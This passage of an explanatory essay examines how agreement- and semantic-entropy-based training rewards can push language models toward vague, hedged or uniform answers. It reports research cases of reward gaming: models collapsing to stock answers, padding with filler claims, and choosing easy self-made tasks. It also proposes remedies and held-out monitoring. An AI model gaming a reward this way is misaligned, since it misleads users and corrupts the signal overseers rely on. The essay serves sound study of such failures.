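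With a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on seven question sets to 34.6%, from 29.9% without the search reward. Other multipliers gave between 30.4% and 32.7% in no clear order, so part of the 0.6 multiplier's advantage over them may be chance. Hu and colleagues didn't train on the entropy reward, so the experiments don't show what effect it would have had.

### The incentive to say "France"

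Now suppose a model assigns 100% probability to a woman having been born in France, split equally between Paris and Lyon. It could name a city each time or always answer "France". The next table gives the semantic entropy and average rewards for these and some other policies, again assuming that Paris is correct.

| Policy | Entropy | Agreement reward | Reward for the correct city |
|---|---|---|---|
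| "Paris" half the time, "Lyon" half the time | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always "France" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "Paris" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "Lyon" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A reward for agreement favours answering "France" over giving answers split between cities, while a reward for the correct city does the opposite. But the agreement reward doesn't favour "France" over always answering "Lyon" or always refusing, because the last four policies all earn the maximum. What the model learns therefore depends on how it behaves before training and how training changes it.

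If the model never says "France", training can't reinforce that answer. In most sets of samples, one city will appear slightly more often than the others by chance, and the reward will increase its share until the model nearly always names it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is right. PaLM 2 seldom gave less specific answers in Yona and colleagues' tests, so with this training it would probably have settled on a single invented city rather than the country.

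If some sampled answers are "France", the comparison rule matters. The next table gives the advantages from EMPO's formula under the strict rule, which requires mutual entailment, and the relaxed rule, which also accepts one-way entailment. The calculation ignores the entropy limits. The greedy results are averages over random orders of the answers.

| Ten samples | Comparison rule | Each city | "France" |
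|---|---|---|---|
| Four "Paris", four "Lyon", two "France" | Strict | +0.5 | −2 |
| Four "Paris", four "Lyon", two "France" | Relaxed, greedy sorting | −0.16 | +0.65 |
| Four "Paris", four "Lyon", two "France" | Relaxed, connected components | 0 | 0 |
| Eight different French cities, two "France" | Strict | −0.5 | +2 |

Under the strict rule, "France" is the smallest of three classes in the first row, so training makes it rarer. Under the relaxed rule with greedy sorting, the result depends on which answer comes first. If "France" comes first, all ten answers share a class and none has an advantage. If a city comes first, "France" joins it in a class of six, and the other city has a class of four. "France" then always gets the higher reward, while each city gets it only half the time, so training would make the vague answer more common and both cities less common. With connected components,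 "France" always joins the two cities into one class, and the question has no effect on training.

The strict rule isn't complete protection, though. In the last row, the model has almost no idea which city is right, so two answers of "France" are enough to make the largest class. EMPO's upper entropy limit might exclude this question, since its entropy of 2.16 is close to the maximum for ten answers. But a less extreme case, such as six answers of "France" and two each of "Paris" and "Lyon", would probably fall below the limit, and "France" would gain there too.

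If the grouping ignores hedges, "Paris" and "probably Paris" earn the same reward, so rewarding agreement favours neither. If hedged answers have their own class, training favours whichever wording is already more common.

A graded rule can also favour vagueness. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) describes a system that trains an image generator partly by having a model answer questions about each picture several times. The most common answer scores 1 if it exactly matches the expected one and 0.8 if either contains the other. The total for the question is 0.7 times this score plus 0.3 times the share of answers that agree. Suppose the expected answer is "red car". If half the answers are "red car" and the rest are scattered, the total is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. If every answer is the vaguer "car", the total is slightly higher, at 0.56 + 0.3 = 0.86.

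### Measured drift

There is good evidence that this training can push a model towards uniform answers. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the hardest of their three training sets, its accuracy on new problems rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the agreement reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the problem. The researchers point out that giving the same response to every problem is an optimal policy under this reward. A detector based on semantic entropy would also have rated those answers as certain, so after this kind of training, low entropy is much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

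*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on science questions. Under a majority-vote reward, Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. In the paper's main comparison, only models specialised in mathematics improved with majority voting. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines why majority-vote rewards often work even when the majority is wrong. It says the question of when agreement can safely replace known answers "remains unsettled".

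None of these experiments measured drift towards vague or hedged answers, and most could hardly have detected it, because a mathematical problem usually has one answer at one level of detail. Zhang and colleagues did train models on free-form questions, but they tested those models on multiple-choice questions, where a model can't choose "France" unless it is one of the options. So the calculations above are an argument about incentives, and there is no direct evidence yet that models respond to those incentives by giving vaguer or more hedged answers.

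Rewarding factual accuracy has caused a related problem in long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that, without a reward for relevance, models raised their scores by adding true but less relevant general statements, and that including such a reward mitigated this. In a later comparison, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), about two fifths of the long responses from each method that answered at length contained filler claims, and one method's reward increased with the number of such claims. These models padded their answers rather than replacing "Paris" with "France", but in both cases the safe statement earns reward without helping the user much.

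A model can also make agreement easier by changing the questions. *KnowRL* (2025) describes a model that writes its own tasks and is rewarded for consensus about them. In spot checks, the researchers noticed that the model had drifted towards tasks that were too simple or too complex, so they added filters to remove such tasks.

### Paying for detail

One remedy is to reward specific answers more. On Yona and colleagues' informativeness score, a city gets 1 and "France", one level up, gets exp(−λ), or 0.61 when λ is 0.5. Multiplying this by the agreement reward gives 0.61 for always saying "France" and 0.5 for splitting answers evenly between two cities, so the vague answer still scores higher. The cities score higher only when λ is above log 2, or 0.693. With k equally common cities, λ has to exceed log k, so no fixed value works for every question.

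A larger λ also increases the incentive to say "Lyon" every time, which earns the full reward even if she was born in Paris. The reward for detail therefore has to depend on whether the detail is true. With reference answers, the program could give 1 for the right city, 0.61 for the right country alone and 0 for a wrong city. The model would then do best by naming a city only when its chance of being right is above 0.61, and otherwise naming just the country, which is what a user should want when the model doesn't know the city.

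The reward may also need a penalty for errors. *ConRub-Med* (2026) studied open-ended medical questions. Models rewarded for relevant content but not penalized for mistakes received higher training rewards, but they scored 49.26 on medical tests, compared with 51.51 for models that were also penalized for incorrect content. *ConRub-Med* suggests that longer answers earned credit for partly unsupported content.

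If a reference answer is available, training can also use the direction of entailment. *SePer* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of a search by how much it raises the probability of a reference answer. One version weights each sampled answer by how strongly it entails the reference. If the reference is "Paris", then "Paris, in her aunt's flat" should get nearly full weight and "France" very little. The paper uses this measure for evaluation, but the same weights could serve as a reward.

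### Fixing the target and checking from outside

Even without reference answers, a program can set the level of detail that a question calls for. For "In which city was she born?", it could give the agreement reward only to answers that identify a single city, so "France" and "I don't know" would earn nothing. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar principle to long answers by preparing a checklist of facts for each question before training, which stops the target from shifting with the model's answers. However, requiring a city pushes the model to guess when it doesn't know, and rewarding agreement then trains it to give the same guess each time.

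Another precaution is to keep one comparison rule out of training and use it only for monitoring. If the training judge wrongly treats some answers as equivalent and the model learns to exploit this, the reward will rise but agreement under the held-out rule won't. This might have exposed the trouble with DeBERTa early. It wouldn't expose a model that always says "France", because ten identical answers agree under any sensible rule. To catch that, the monitor would also have to count how many answers name a city and how many are refusals.

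Training for agreement across different wordings has a similar limit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) trains on both original and rephrased questions, and its voting accuracy stayed stable in experiments where the accuracy of plain majority voting fell sharply. But a model can repeat a vague answer such as "France" as easily for a rephrased question as for the original.

The reward can come from a separate judge instead of from agreement. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a model this way without reference answers, and its share of correct answers rose from 37.0% to 52.1%. When a question asks for a city, this kind of reward discourages the answer "France" only if the judge rejects it.

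Even a small set of questions with known answers provides a check that the model can't pass just by agreeing with itself. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using such a set to decide when to stop training, before accuracy collapses. To catch vague answers too, the set would need questions that ask for something specific, such as a city, and marking that rejects a broader answer, such as the country. If every training question has a known answer, the reward doesn't have to be based on agreement. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a method called SEED-GRPO keeps the reward for correct answers and uses semantic entropy only to adjust the size of the advantage.
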